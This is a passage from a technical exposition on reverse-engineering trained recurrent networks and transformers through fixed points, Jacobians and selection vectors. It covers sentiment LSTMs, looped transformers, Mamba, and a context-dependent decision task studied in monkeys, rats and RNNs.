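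Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units on this task. Its outputs fed back into the units, and training changed only the output weights. They drove the network through all 24 possible switches of a single bit, drew 600 states at random from these trajectories, and minimised $q$ from each of them with the input at zero. The searches ended at 26 distinct fixed points, which differ in how many unstable directions they have:

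| Number of fixed points | Unstable directions | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | One attractor for each memory |
| 16 | 1 | Saddles between memories |
| 2 | 4 | No evident use |

To see which memories a saddle connects, one starts the network slightly to either side of it along the unstable direction and lets it run. The two trajectories end at different memories. The saddle's other 999 directions are stable, and the states that flow into it form a surface separating states that lead to one memory from states that lead to the other. A pulse switches the bit if it carries the state across this surface. Trajectories from the two fixed points with four unstable directions appear to reach three memories, but Sussillo and Barak saw no obvious purpose in that. Training optimizes the network's outputs, and nothing in it removes fixed points that don't make those outputs worse.

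This account predicts what should happen when a pulse is too weak. For the switch from $(-1,-1,-1)$ to $(1,-1,-1)$, Sussillo and Barak increased the pulse size from 0 to 1 in small steps. Larger pulses brought the state closer to the saddle, until the pulse was large enough for the state to cross over and settle at the new memory.

The experiment is informative because it identifies the saddle that carries this switch, in a network where some pairs of memories have more than one saddle between them. The threshold itself is expected, since any continuous system with two attractors has a boundary between them. Measuring how long the network takes to settle would be a sharper test. Near a saddle whose unstable eigenvalue is $\lambda$, a displacement $d$ along the unstable direction takes a time $\ln(D/d)/\lambda$ to grow to size $D$. Each halving of $d$ therefore adds $0.69/\lambda$ to the settling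 time, an amount the Jacobian alone determines.

### A fixed point that the trajectory never visits

The sine-wave generator from the previous section is less straightforward, because its state circles a fixed point at a distance without settling. For each of its 51 input values, the 200-unit network has a fixed point in the middle of the corresponding oscillation. For the four slowest oscillations, Sussillo and Barak found a second fixed point outside the loop, which they set aside because the other 47 worked without one.

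Every central fixed point has two unstable directions, which span a plane of rotation, and 198 stable ones, which pull the state towards that plane. The rotation speed predicted by the unstable eigenvalues closely matches the required frequency, as described in the previous section. The input therefore sets the frequency by determining where the fixed point lies and how fast the state rotates around it.

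Nothing guarantees such a match so far from the fixed point. A counterexample is the van der Pol oscillator, a textbook model of a circuit that sustains its own rhythm:

$$\frac{d^2x}{dt^2} - 2(1-x^2)\frac{dx}{dt} + x = 0.$$

Both eigenvalues at the system's only fixed point equal 1, so the linear system does not rotate, but the full system oscillates with a period of about 7.6. Sussillo and Barak checked their own case by comparing terms of the expansion around the fixed point, and found that the linear term was at least twice as large as the quadratic one along all 51 trajectories. That margin is modest, and the agreement in frequency is better evidence. An input value between two of the trained ones would provide a further test, because the fixed point there should predict a frequency the network was never trained to produce.

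### Counting words along a line

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, extended the method to language. They trained four kinds of RNN on three collections of reviews to read a review one word at a time and then classify it as positive or negative. Three of the four are gated, meaning the network computes at each step how much of its old state to keep. The best known gated network is the LSTM (long short-term memory).

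In an LSTM trained on reviews from the website Yelp, they found about 500 approximate fixed points spread along a curve. This suggested a line attractor that stores the running verdict, and they derived four predictions from it:

- The fixed points form a line that runs in the direction the output weights read.
- Without input, the state quickly reaches the line and then barely moves.
- Positive and negative words push the state in opposite directions.
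- The recurrent dynamics turn each push into movement along the line.

All four held. The last two depend on how a linear system handles a push. If a word $x$ comes $k$ steps before the end of the review, its effect on the final state is approximately

$$\sum_a \lambda_a^k \; r_a \,\big(\ell_a^{\top} J^{\mathrm{inp}} x\big).$$

Here $J^{\mathrm{inp}}$ is the input Jacobian, and $J^{\mathrm{inp}}x$ is the immediate push. The left eigenvector $\ell_a$ determines how much of the push enters mode $a$, the factor $\lambda_a^k$ gives the share that remains after $k$ steps, and the right eigenvector $r_a$ gives the direction in which the result appears. On a line attractor, one eigenvalue is close to 1, and after enough steps only its term remains. Its left eigenvector, the selection vector, determines how far a push finally moves the state along the line. The push can point in a different direction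 from the selection vector or the line, because left and right eigenvectors differ in non-normal dynamics. Words such as "amazing" and "horrible" had large projections of opposite sign onto the selection vector, and neutral words had projections near zero.

The slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 words and the next two about 100. The average Yelp review has about 175 words, so by its end the slowest mode retains 84% of the first word's contribution, while a mode with a time constant of 100 retains 17%.

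The same arrangement appeared in nearly every combination of network and dataset. A standard RNN trained on Yelp was an exception. It had an unstable oscillation and was slightly less accurate than a bag-of-words model, which adds up one fixed score per word and ignores word order.

A pure line attractor amounts to a bag-of-words model, so it cannot account for the LSTM's higher accuracy on Yelp reviews (95.05%, compared with 93.37% for the bag of words).

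### How "not" changes the next word

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo traced the missing accuracy to modifiers, words that push the state off the line for a few steps. To identify modifiers without a predefined list, they measured how much the input Jacobian changed after the network read each of the 10,000 most common words. Most words changed it very little, but "not", "never", "very" and "definitely" changed it a lot.

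The pushes from all these words lie almost in one plane, which contains 96.2% of their variance. Negating words occupy one part of the plane and intensifying words another. Within it, the state decays back towards the line with time constants of about 2.6 and 4.3 words, so four words after "not" about 21% of the displacement remains in one direction and 39% in the other. While the state is off the line, a word $x$ changes the output by roughly

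$$w^{\top}\Big[J^{\mathrm{inp}}_{*} + \sum_p \big(m_p^{\top}(h - h^*)\big) A_p\Big]x,$$

where $w$ holds the output weights, $J^{\mathrm{inp}}_{*}$ is the input Jacobian on the line, $h-h^*$ is the displacement from it, $m_p$ is a direction in the modifier space and $A_p$ is a fixed matrix. The size of the displacement thus scales a correction to the effect of every word that follows. Three such corrections reproduced 98% of the variation in the input Jacobian across modifiers.

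To test this, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed the modifier component from the state after every word. The network still added up positive and negative words, but "not" and "extremely" lost their effect, and accuracy fell about as much as when they shuffled the words of each review. Removing the same number of random directions made a negligible difference, which suggests that the drop wasn't just a result of interfering with the state.

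The analysis also revealed an unexpected effect. The network's learned starting state lies far from the line, with a large component in the modifier plane, so it acts like an intensifier on the opening words of a review. Removing this component reduced the number of correctly classified test reviews by 68, or 0.17% of the total, while removing a random plane did not reduce it.

Finally, they added the mechanism to the bag-of-words model, giving it modifiers whose effects decay over time and extra weight for the beginning and end of a review. This raised its Yelp accuracy from 93.57% to 95.63%, closing about 90% of the gap to the RNN they had studied, which reached 95.84%. On IMDB film reviews, the same additions raised accuracy from 89.47% to 90.75%, above the 89.63% of the same kind of RNN but below the 91.59% of an LSTM.

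### Motifs that several tasks share

Each network discussed so far was trained on one task. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained single networks on 15 tasks modelled on animal experiments. In most of these tasks, the network receives one or two directions on a circle and outputs a direction, while a separate rule input specifies the task. After a delay, the network must output the direction it received in MemoryPro, and the opposite direction in MemoryAnti.

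Apart from noise, the inputs stay constant within each period of a trial, such as the stimulus, the delay and the response, so each period has its own fixed points. Driscoll and colleagues use the term dynamical motif for the dynamics around a set of fixed points that carry out one computation under a given input. In a network trained only on MemoryPro, the delay motif is a ring attractor, a closed loop of stable states, one for each direction. During the delay, the ring lies in the null space of the output weights, so it does not affect the output. When the signal to respond arrives, the ring rotates out of that null space, and the network responds in the stored direction.

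To find out whether two tasks use the same motif, Driscoll and colleagues blend their inputs,

$$u(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,u_A + \alpha\,u_B,$$

and search for fixed points as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. If the relevant points move smoothly and keep their stability, they count the motif as shared. By this standard MemoryPro and MemoryAnti share a ring attractor, and two categorisation tasks share a pair of point attractors together with the unstable point that separates the categories. For a pair of tasks with little in common, the relevant fixed point jumped partway through the blend.

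A smooth path between two motifs shows that they are connected. But Driscoll and colleagues acknowledge that a jump on one path does not prove the motifs are separate, because another way of blending the inputs might avoid the jump.

In networks whose units cannot have negative activity, different motifs tend to use different clusters of units. Driscoll and colleagues tested what the motifs do by silencing one cluster at a time. Silencing a cluster that was active in delayed responses impaired only tasks with a delayed response. The fixed points of the stimulus period hardly moved, but in the response period the ring no longer rotated into the directions that affect the output. Silencing a cluster involved in "anti" responses impaired MemoryAnti and left the dynamics of MemoryPro almost intact. The motifs thus account for which tasks fail after a lesion and at what point in the trial.

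However, the clusters correspond only loosely to motifs. The boundary between clusters depends on an arbitrary threshold, and the researchers combined neighbouring clusters for two of the six lesions. In networks with tanh units, the motifs do not align with individual units, so silencing units would be a poor way to isolate a motif.

Driscoll and colleagues complemented the lesions with a learning experiment. They trained networks on two tasks that together contain the parts of MemoryAnti, then froze every weight except those from a new rule input. These networks learned MemoryAnti about as fast as networks that had trained on all 14 other tasks. Networks with no earlier training on an "anti" task learned it much more slowly or not at all.

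### What a tested explanation requires

**New inputs.** An account of a mechanism should predict responses to inputs that weren't used to form it. Fitting the original trajectories is a weaker test because it is easy to find an account that does so, especially in a plot of the two or three directions with the most variance. Such a plot also leaves out the modifier plane of the sentiment network. The graded pulses in the flip-flop experiment were new inputs, since the network normally received full-size pulses.

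**Interventions.** A lesion can show that a network needs some part, and a rebuilt model or a transfer experiment can show that the part is sufficient. Both kinds of evidence are more convincing when the account also predicts what will stay intact and when researchers make a matched change elsewhere. Researchers can also perturb the weights, as Sussillo and Barak did by adding random noise to all the recurrent weights of the network that averages its last two pulses. If a plane of slow points holds the two values, small errors in the weights should make the stored values drift, and drift was the main fault. The slow points stayed in roughly the same place but became less slow, and the mean squared error stayed below 0.01.

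The error of a linear approximation has to be measured over the whole period that the explanation covers. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that their approximation predicted the LSTM's next state with an error of about 10%. Over many steps these errors accumulated and the trajectories diverged, and the linearised network classified reviews much worse than the original. A linear model trained directly on the reviews scored only about 3% below the LSTM, so linear dynamics are nearly sufficient for the task. The linearisation describes what each word does when the network reads it, but it does not reproduce this network's behaviour over a whole review.

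A small one-step prediction error can also come with a large error in the estimated duration of memory. Estimating an eigenvalue as 0.99 when it is actually 0.999 changes a one-step prediction by less than 1%, but shortens the estimated time constant from about 1,000 words to 100.

### From recurrent networks to current AI models

Most language models today are transformers, which pass every token (a word or part of a word) through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to a running sum for each token, a vector called the residual stream. A looped transformer passes the tokens through the same layers repeatedly. State-space models such as Mamba process the tokens in order and carry a state from one to the next, as an RNN does. How far the methods above apply depends on what counts as time in each design.

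| Architecture | One step in time | Rule at each step | Fixed points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looped transformer | One pass through the repeated layers | Same rule, usually with the same text | Many models approach them |
| State-space model | One token | Same rule, new input | One for each constant input to a layer |
| Standard transformer | One layer | A different rule | None in general |

### Looped transformers

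Looped transformers are recurrent networks, and they have provided one of the most exact tests of a mechanism so far. Kim (2026), in *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, trained small looped transformers to report whether a number $h$ is positive or negative, in some trials after the number had disappeared. In many of the trained networks, each answer has its own stable fixed point. As evidence for one answer grows, the fixed point for the other answer approaches a saddle, and the two merge and vanish at a critical value of $h$. Just beyond that value, the state must pass slowly through the region where they merged, known as a ghost.

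Close to the merger, only one direction matters. If $u$ is the position along it and $\varepsilon$ is the distance of $h$ from the critical value, then

$$u_{t+1} = u_t + g\varepsilon + b u_t^2,$$

where $g$ and $b$ are derivatives of the trained network at the merger. For positive $\varepsilon$, the state needs about $\pi/(2\sqrt{gb\,\varepsilon})$ loops to get through. At the same distance on the other side, where the stable fixed point still exists, its largest eigenvalue falls short of 1 by $2\sqrt{gb\,\varepsilon}$. The product of the two quantities is $\pi$, whatever the values of $g$ and $b$. Across seven networks, Kim measured $3.146 \pm 0.017$. The passage times themselves agreed with the prediction to within a few per cent, with no fitted parameters.

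These models have states of only 16 to 20 dimensions and receive a single input token. In another network with the same perfect accuracy, the fixed point lost its stability to a slow rotation instead of vanishing, and the timing law did not apply.

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) looked for fixed points in full language models. They ran each model for 128 loops on mathematics problems and measured how quickly the state approached its final value. Three models (Huginn, Parcae and a Llama model converted to loops) settled rapidly, while a fourth, Ouro, kept drifting. In the models that settle, each layer has its own fixed point, which the state after that layer reaches, so the state then follows the same closed path in every loop.

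They attribute much of the difference to design. Models that receive the original text again on every loop tend to settle. In some of these models the update has the form

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B e + \text{nonlinear terms},$$

with $e$ the text, and Blayney and colleagues intervened on $A$ directly. They trained small versions of Parcae in which a single number $\rho$ replaced the matrix, using at most 16 loops in training. With $\rho = 0.25$ the model remained stable when they ran it for up to 128 loops. With $\rho = 1$ the state kept growing and predictions worsened beyond the trained range. Kim's results show why $A$ alone cannot settle the question of stability. All of Kim's networks had a linear part with a largest eigenvalue of 0.90 in magnitude, yet in some of them the full Jacobian, which includes the nonlinear terms, still reached 1.

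Even a correct fixed point may reveal little about how a looped model computes. In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had looped transformers compute the running product of a list of permutations at every position. The models worked from left to right, solving a constant number of positions per loop. That number was close to the length of the training lists divided by the number of training loops, so a model trained with one loop per position advanced one position per loop.

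Once such a model reaches its fixed point, further loops change nothing, and the Jacobians of successive loops agree regardless of how the model got there. In a pilot study, Zhang and colleagues trained 64 looped models to perfect accuracy on two simpler tasks. On longer inputs, the models' accuracy ranged from 0 to 100%, and none of the measurements made near the fixed point distinguished the accurate models from the inaccurate ones. For instance, in all 50 models with enough examples to test, every solved example remained solved when a single loop was skipped.

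Zhang and colleagues instead record the loop after which the answer at each position stops changing. If the number of loops needed grows in proportion to the length of the list, the model works serially. If it grows with the logarithm of the length, the model combines results in parallel. They checked this measure by altering the state at one position in one loop and tracking the effect, which spread at the speed they had measured.

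In the flip-flop task, inputs arrive one after another and the network rests at a fixed point between them, so the fixed points are its memories. A looped transformer instead typically has the whole problem from the start, and the fixed point holds the finished answer.

Looped language models add further complications. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) reports that the tokens of one text converge after different numbers of loops in Huginn, and that this number is only weakly related to a token's position. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) studied models that had to take eight steps through a graph. A model trained with six loops advanced unevenly from loop to loop, even though every loop used the same weights. The states of some looped models also circle or drift instead of settling. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) reports that it is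 unclear whether this motion supports the computation or is a slowly decaying mode that only delays its end.

### State-space models

In Mamba, time runs along the text, as in the sentiment networks, but the update within a layer is simpler. As *Mamba Modulation* (2025) explains, training fixes one set of decay rates, while the step size and the input and output weights depend on the current token. One component of the state then follows

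$$h_t = e^{-a\Delta_t}\,h_{t-1} + \beta_t,$$

where $a$ is a positive decay rate, $\Delta_t$ is the step size for the current token, and $\beta_t$ is what that token adds. For a given sequence of inputs to the layer this equation is exactly linear in the state, so linearising it introduces no error. If the input stays constant, there is a single fixed point at $\beta/(1-e^{-a\Delta})$, and it is always stable. A layer of this kind cannot contain two attractors with a saddle between them.

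The recurrence could still store a bit, because a step size $\Delta_t$ close to zero keeps the old value and a large one replaces it with the new input. This memory depends on how tokens control the step size, which a list of fixed points for constant inputs does not show. The decay rates also leave out this dependence on tokens. *Infrared Universality of Collective Dynamics across Transformer and State-Space Architectures* (2026) reads the rates directly from the trained parameters, but cautions that they are not the time scales of the whole block, because the current token modifies each transition and other components act outside the recurrence.

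The eigenvalues still strictly limit what such a model can do. A state can track whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones by multiplying itself by $-1$ at every one and by $+1$ at every zero. In the equation above, however, the factor $e^{-a\Delta_t}$ is always positive. *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (2025) identifies this restriction as the reason Mamba cannot solve the task. Such a firm negative result from the spectrum is rare in the analysis of trained networks.

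A state-space model also has depth, with a residual stream as well as a recurrent state. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) uses Jacobians to read concepts from both in several Mamba models and finds that they carry complementary information, so an account based on either one alone would be incomplete. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) treats depth as time in an idealised model and proves that, from almost every starting arrangement, the later tokens converge to the first token or its mirror image. As with the flip-flop, the proof relies on the states in between having a positive eigenvalue, so almost no trajectory stays there.

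### Layers as time steps in standard transformers

In an ordinary transformer every layer has its own weights. The state after one layer is the input to a different rule, so a state that one layer leaves unchanged has no reason to stay put in the next. Eigenvalues lose their usual meaning too. Consider two layers with the Jacobians

$$J_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 10 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 10 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

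All eigenvalues of $J_1$ and $J_2$ are zero, and applying either layer's matrix twice would erase any displacement. But applying $J_1$ and then $J_2$ multiplies a displacement along the second axis by 100.

The product of the Jacobians is still meaningful, because it describes how a small change at an early layer affects a later one. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed exact Jacobians for every layer of three language models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the product over all 32 layers had an effective rank of 6.7, so disturbing the input had a substantial effect at the end in only about seven of 4,096 directions. In OLMo 3 7B, the effective rank fell from about 326 before training to about 42 afterwards, so the narrowing there is mostly a result of learning.

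Fernando and Guitchounts then removed the non-normal part of each Jacobian while keeping its eigenvalues the same. The effective rank for Llama rose from 7.1 to 45.4, so most of the narrowing comes from how the layers' directions feed into one another, which can't be seen from the eigenvalues alone. They changed the chain of linear approximations and not the running model, so the test does not establish what the narrowing contributes to the model's predictions.

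They also found that about 98% of the eigenvalues come in complex pairs, which is close to the share in a random matrix. A random matrix of this size with independent, normally distributed entries has on average about 51 real eigenvalues out of 4,096, so nearly 99% are complex. The high share is therefore weak evidence for their interpretation that the models route information through rotations. A rotation in one layer also need not continue in the next. Fernando and Guitchounts found that the directions one layer writes most strongly align only slightly better than chance with those the next layer reads most strongly.

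*Transformer Dynamics* (2025) describes the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B as partly self-correcting after a disturbance. In an RNN, a return to the original path would be evidence of an attractor, but a transformer's layers differ from one another, so the return could also happen because several later layers each happen to suppress that disturbance.

Similar representations do not establish similar dynamics either. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*, trained RNNs to classify a noisy signal in many ways at once, and the networks stored their running estimate on a two-dimensional continuous attractor. Transformers trained on the same problem developed a similar, well-separated representation of the estimate. But a transformer can use every earlier observation to recompute the average at each step, so it can form the same representation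 without an attractor.

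## Three mechanisms for one decision task

In a context-dependent decision task, every stimulus has two features, and a cue indicates which one is relevant. The subject has to add up noisy evidence about that feature, ignore the other and report a choice. The same stimulus can therefore require opposite responses on different trials. Monkeys, rats and RNNs can all learn this task, and at least three mechanisms could produce the same choices.

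### The monkey recordings

Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, trained two macaques to judge either the main direction of motion or the main colour of a patch of moving dots, depending on a cue. The patch appeared for 750 milliseconds, and the monkey answered by looking at one of two targets.

The researchers recorded 388 single neurons and 1,014 multi-unit signals in and around the frontal eye field, a part of the prefrontal cortex that helps select eye movements. They recorded most of these units in separate sessions, so they built the population state by combining each unit's average responses over trials. They then used regression to find four axes in state space, one each for choice, motion, colour and context.

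In the recordings, motion moved the state along the motion axis by a similar amount whether or not it was relevant. Strong irrelevant motion even moved the state further than relevant motion of intermediate strength, although the irrelevant motion hardly affected the monkey's choices and the relevant motion affected them a lot. These results did not fit the early selection that many neuroscientists expected, in which the brain filters out the irrelevant feature before it reaches the prefrontal cortex.

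Mante and colleagues also considered whether the motion axis turns towards the choice axis when motion is relevant, or the choice axis turns towards the motion axis. They rejected both explanations because the axes pointed in nearly the same directions in the two contexts. The exception was colour in the second monkey. The activity pattern for colour closely resembled the pattern for a choice, so they could neither accept nor reject early selection there.

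### The trained network

The researchers then trained an RNN on the same problem. It received two noisy sensory inputs and two context inputs, and had to output $+1$ or $-1$ at the end of the stimulus. According to *Biologically plausible learning in recurrent neural networks reproduces neural dynamics*, they trained it with Hessian-free optimisation. The trained network's trajectories resembled the monkeys', including the large response to the irrelevant feature.

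With the sensory inputs off, the network had a line of fixed points in each context, with a stable attractor at each end, one for each choice. The context input changed the flow field, so only one line existed at a time. Mante and colleagues placed the network on a line and gave it a one-millisecond pulse of motion. The pulse initially moved the state a similar distance along the line in both contexts. When motion was relevant, the state then moved further in that direction as it settled, but when motion was irrelevant, it moved back and cancelled the initial shift.

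The selection vector, which the previous section introduced for the sentiment networks, explains this difference. In the decision network it pointed towards the relevant input and was orthogonal to the irrelevant one. The context changed the vector's direction but not the directions of the line or the sensory inputs. Mante and colleagues proposed that the prefrontal cortex selects evidence in this way.

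Selecting the relevant input with a selection vector does not require a perfect line attractor, and two trained variants did it without one. One, trained with an urgency signal that pushes the state towards a decision even without evidence, had a curve of drifting slow points. The other, trained only on strong stimuli without noise, had a saddle between two attractors. The RNN of Smith and colleagues, trained together with a switching linear model, also had a selection vector nearly orthogonal to the irrelevant input.

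However, the sensory signals in the monkeys' cortex faded before the dots disappeared, whereas those in the network lasted until the input ended. Although the trajectories were similar, William Newsome, the senior researcher on the study, said his team did not yet know whether the brain really works this way (Cognitive Neuroscience Society, 2013).

### Deriving the selection vector

Let $r$ be the displacement of the state from a fixed point on the line. After a brief pulse, the linearised dynamics are $dr/dt = Mr$. One eigenvalue of $M$ is zero, and the others have negative real parts. The zero eigenvalue has a right eigenvector $\rho$, which points along the line, and a left eigenvector $s$:

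$$M\rho = 0, \qquad s^{\top}M = 0.$$

Multiplying the equation of motion by $s^{\top}$ gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}(s\cdot r) = s^{\top}Mr = 0.$$

The quantity $s\cdot r$ therefore stays constant while the state settles. A pulse $i$ starts the state at $r=i$, so this constant is $s\cdot i$. Eventually the other modes decay and the state returns to the line at some point $c\rho$. Since $s\cdot(c\rho)$ must still equal $s\cdot i$, scaling $s$ so that $s\cdot\rho=1$ gives

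$$c = s\cdot i.$$

The vector $s$ is the selection vector, and $s\cdot i$ is how far the pulse finally moves the state along the line. This is also why the network always settled along a path orthogonal to $s$, since any other path would change $s\cdot r$.

If $M$ is symmetric, $s$ and $\rho$ point in the same direction, so only the part of a pulse along the line has a lasting effect. A network that selects between inputs by rotating $s$ while the line stays fixed therefore needs non-normal dynamics.

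Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024) derive the same result in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* by expressing the state in terms of eigenvectors. If the eigenvectors are the columns of a matrix $V$, the selection vector is the top row of $V^{-1}$. They call it the top row of $V$ in the text, but use the inverse in their equations.

### Three ways to change the effect of a pulse

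To solve the task, a network needs $s\cdot i$ to be larger when a feature is relevant than when it is irrelevant. Either vector can change. Let the subscripts R and I mark the two contexts, a bar the average over them, and $\Delta$ the relevant value minus the irrelevant one. Pagan and colleagues write the difference as

$$s_R\cdot i_R - s_I\cdot i_I = \Delta s\cdot\bar{i} + \bar{s}\cdot\Delta i_{\perp} + \bar{s}\cdot\Delta i_{\parallel}.$$

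This is an identity, as multiplying out the right-hand side confirms. Its terms define three components:

- **Selection-vector modulation**, $\Delta s\cdot\bar{i}$, comes from a change in the recurrent dynamics.
- **Indirect input modulation**, $\bar{s}\cdot\Delta i_{\perp}$, comes from a change in the input that is orthogonal to the choice axis. The recurrent dynamics later turn this change into movement along the axis.
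- **Direct input modulation**, $\bar{s}\cdot\Delta i_{\parallel}$, comes from a change in the input along the choice axis itself.

Pagan and colleagues plot the share of each component as a position in a triangle, with a pure mechanism at each corner. Because the components always add up to the total, every network that solves the task with a line attractor and parallel choice axes can be described this way. Evidence for the theory therefore has to come from measurements that depend on a network's position in the triangle, not from the fact that it has one.

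### A worked example

Suppose the state has two coordinates. The coordinate $x$ is the position along the choice axis, which points along $(1,0)$, and $y$ is the position off it. If the selection vector is $(1,a)$ and activity off the axis decays at rate 1, the dynamics are

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a\,y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -y.$$

After a pulse $(x_0,y_0)$, the position along the choice axis is

$$x(t) = x_0 + a\,y_0\,(1-e^{-t}),$$

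which approaches $x_0+a\,y_0 = s\cdot i$. Each row of the table gives a pure mechanism:

| Mechanism | Feature relevant | Feature irrelevant | Difference in $x$ between contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-vector modulation | $s=(1,1)$, $i=(0,1)$ | $s=(1,0)$, $i=(0,1)$ | $1-e^{-t}$ |
| Indirect input modulation | $s=(1,1)$, $i=(0,1)$ | $s=(1,1)$, $i=(0,0)$ | $1-e^{-t}$ |
| Direct input modulation | $s=(1,1)$, $i=(1,0)$ | $s=(1,1)$, $i=(0,0)$ | $1$ |

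In all three rows, the pulse ultimately moves the state by 1 when it is relevant and by 0 when it is irrelevant, so the mechanisms cannot be distinguished from the choices alone. Measuring $x$ over time identifies direct input modulation, because under that mechanism $x$ differs between contexts as soon as the pulse arrives. Under the other two mechanisms, the difference starts at zero and reaches 63% of its final value after one time unit.

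Networks can also combine mechanisms. If direct input modulation accounts for a share $d$ of the effect, the difference is

$$1-(1-d)e^{-t},$$

which starts at $d$. The starting value divided by the final value therefore gives the direct share, but the curve contains no information about how the remaining $1-d$ divides between selection-vector and indirect input modulation.

Input modulation does not have to remove the irrelevant input completely, as early selection would, although both kinds in the table do. Suppose we add a third coordinate that decays without affecting $x$, so that $s=(1,1,0)$ in both contexts. If the input is $(0,1,3)$ when relevant and $(0,0,3)$ when irrelevant, the final effects are still 1 and 0, but the stimulus strongly drives the third coordinate in both contexts. Measured along the average direction of the two inputs, the irrelevant response is 95% as large as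 the relevant one. A large response to an irrelevant feature, such as the one in the monkeys, is therefore compatible with input modulation.

The component of the input along the choice axis is also easy to miss. Mante and colleagues made their motion and colour axes orthogonal to the choice axis, so it appears in their plots together with the evidence the monkey has already accumulated.

### How the choice of variables affects the answer

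The 2013 analysis of the trained network could only have found selection-vector modulation. Pagan, Valente and colleagues (2023), in *Brief technical note on linearizing recurrent neural networks (RNNs)*, traced this to the variables that the earlier study used. One can describe an RNN by the activation of each unit or by its firing rate. Let $v$ contain the strengths with which a stimulus reaches the units, and let $D$ be, as before, the diagonal matrix of the units' slopes, here called gains. With $x$ now standing for the displacement of all the activations and $r$ for that of the firing rates, the linearised equations in continuous time are

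$$\tau\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + JD\,x + v, \qquad \tau\frac{dr}{dt} = -r + DJ\,r + D\,v.$$

The context input moves the fixed points, which changes the gains $D$. In the equation for activations, the input is $v$ in both contexts, so the whole difference between contexts must come from the recurrent dynamics. The input in the equation for firing rates is $Dv$, which can change with context.

Both equations give the same trajectories because $r=Dx$. The selection vectors satisfy $s_x = D\,s_r$, so $s_x\cdot v = s_r\cdot Dv$, and each pulse has the same final effect in both equations. Only the division of that effect between $s$ and $i$ differs.

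A network of two units is enough to demonstrate the problem. The first unit excites itself just strongly enough to cancel its leak, the second excites the first, and the stimulus drives only the second:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad v = \begin{pmatrix}0\\ 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose the first unit's gain is always 1, and the second unit's gain is 1 when the stimulus is relevant. When the stimulus is irrelevant, a strong context input saturates the second unit and brings its gain close to 0. If we describe the network by its firing rates, $s$ is $(1,1)$ in both contexts and the input changes from $(0,1)$ to $(0,0)$, which is indirect input modulation. If we describe it by its activations, the input is $(0,1)$ in both contexts and $s$ changes from $(1,1)$ to $(1,0)$, which is selection-vector modulation. The same network therefore fits either of the first two rows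 of the table, depending on which variables we use.

We have used "mechanism" to mean a flow field and its inputs, regardless of coordinates. The two labels therefore do not always refer to different mechanisms, and which one applies is settled only after we choose what to measure. Pagan and colleagues use firing rates throughout, a sensible choice for experiments that record spikes. "Input modulation" in their scheme also does not have to happen in an earlier brain area. In the two-unit network, for example, the context acts on a unit inside the circuit.

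### Trained and engineered networks

Pagan and colleagues trained 1,000 RNNs, each with 100 units and different random starting weights, and analysed them in terms of firing rates. In this analysis the networks could fall anywhere in the triangle, but most were near the corner for selection-vector modulation. The 2013 conclusion about trained networks therefore still largely held after the change of variables.

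This clustering is evidence about the training method more than about the task. All 1,000 networks were trained with the same optimiser, from starting weights drawn from the same distributions. *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (2023) describes work in which feedforward networks trained on this kind of task reached one of two types of solution, depending on their starting weights. In one type, the input weights stayed at their random starting values. Training 1,000 networks with a single setup can therefore miss solutions that a different setup would produce.

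To obtain such solutions, the researchers started from trained networks and replaced the stimulus input weights $v$. Each of the three components is a fixed linear function of $v$, so they could choose weights that made one component large and the others zero. They also required the pulse to have no effect when it was irrelevant. With 100 weights and only a few conditions, many choices of $v$ work. The fixed points did not move, because the recurrent weights stayed the same and the fixed points are computed with the stimulus off. Changing the input weights was therefore enough to reach any point in the triangle.

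The engineered networks, including those with pure direct input modulation, made choices similar to the rats' and had similar-looking averaged trajectories. The type of plot used to support selection-vector modulation in 2013 therefore could not distinguish it from the alternatives. The response to single pulses did distinguish networks by their share of direct input modulation, as the worked example predicts.

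### The experiment with rats

Single pulses are hard to study with moving dots, which provide evidence continuously. Pagan and colleagues instead played rats 1.3 seconds of brief tones, about 40 per second at random times. Each tone came from the left or the right and had a high or low pitch. In one context, the rat had to turn towards the side with more tones. In the other, it had to turn right if most tones were high and left if most were low. The rats took two to five months to learn the task, and switched between the two rules within about four trials.

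The researchers recorded 3,495 neurons in seven rats, five with electrodes in the frontal orienting fields and two with electrodes in the medial prefrontal cortex. The frontal orienting fields may be the rat's counterpart of the monkey's frontal eye field. Silencing this region in three other rats impaired their performance. As in the monkeys, averaged activity contained clear signals about both the relevant and the irrelevant feature.

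Because the researchers knew when each tone occurred, they used regression to estimate how a single tone changed the firing of every neuron over the next 0.65 seconds. They projected this response onto the choice axis, subtracted the response in the irrelevant context from the response in the relevant one, and fitted a line to the difference. A flat line indicates direct input modulation, while a rising line indicates selection-vector modulation, indirect input modulation or both. The method recovered the correct pattern in RNNs whose mechanism was known.

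The slopes varied considerably between rats, even though all seven performed well. Slopes for the two features also differed within the same rat, with no apparent correlation between them. A rat may therefore select location and pitch in different ways, as the theory allows, since each feature can have its own mixture.

The theory links these slopes to behaviour. If a rat decides at time $T$ according to its position on the choice axis, the difference between contexts in the influence of a tone at time $t$ should be proportional to

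$$1-(1-d)e^{-(T-t)},$$

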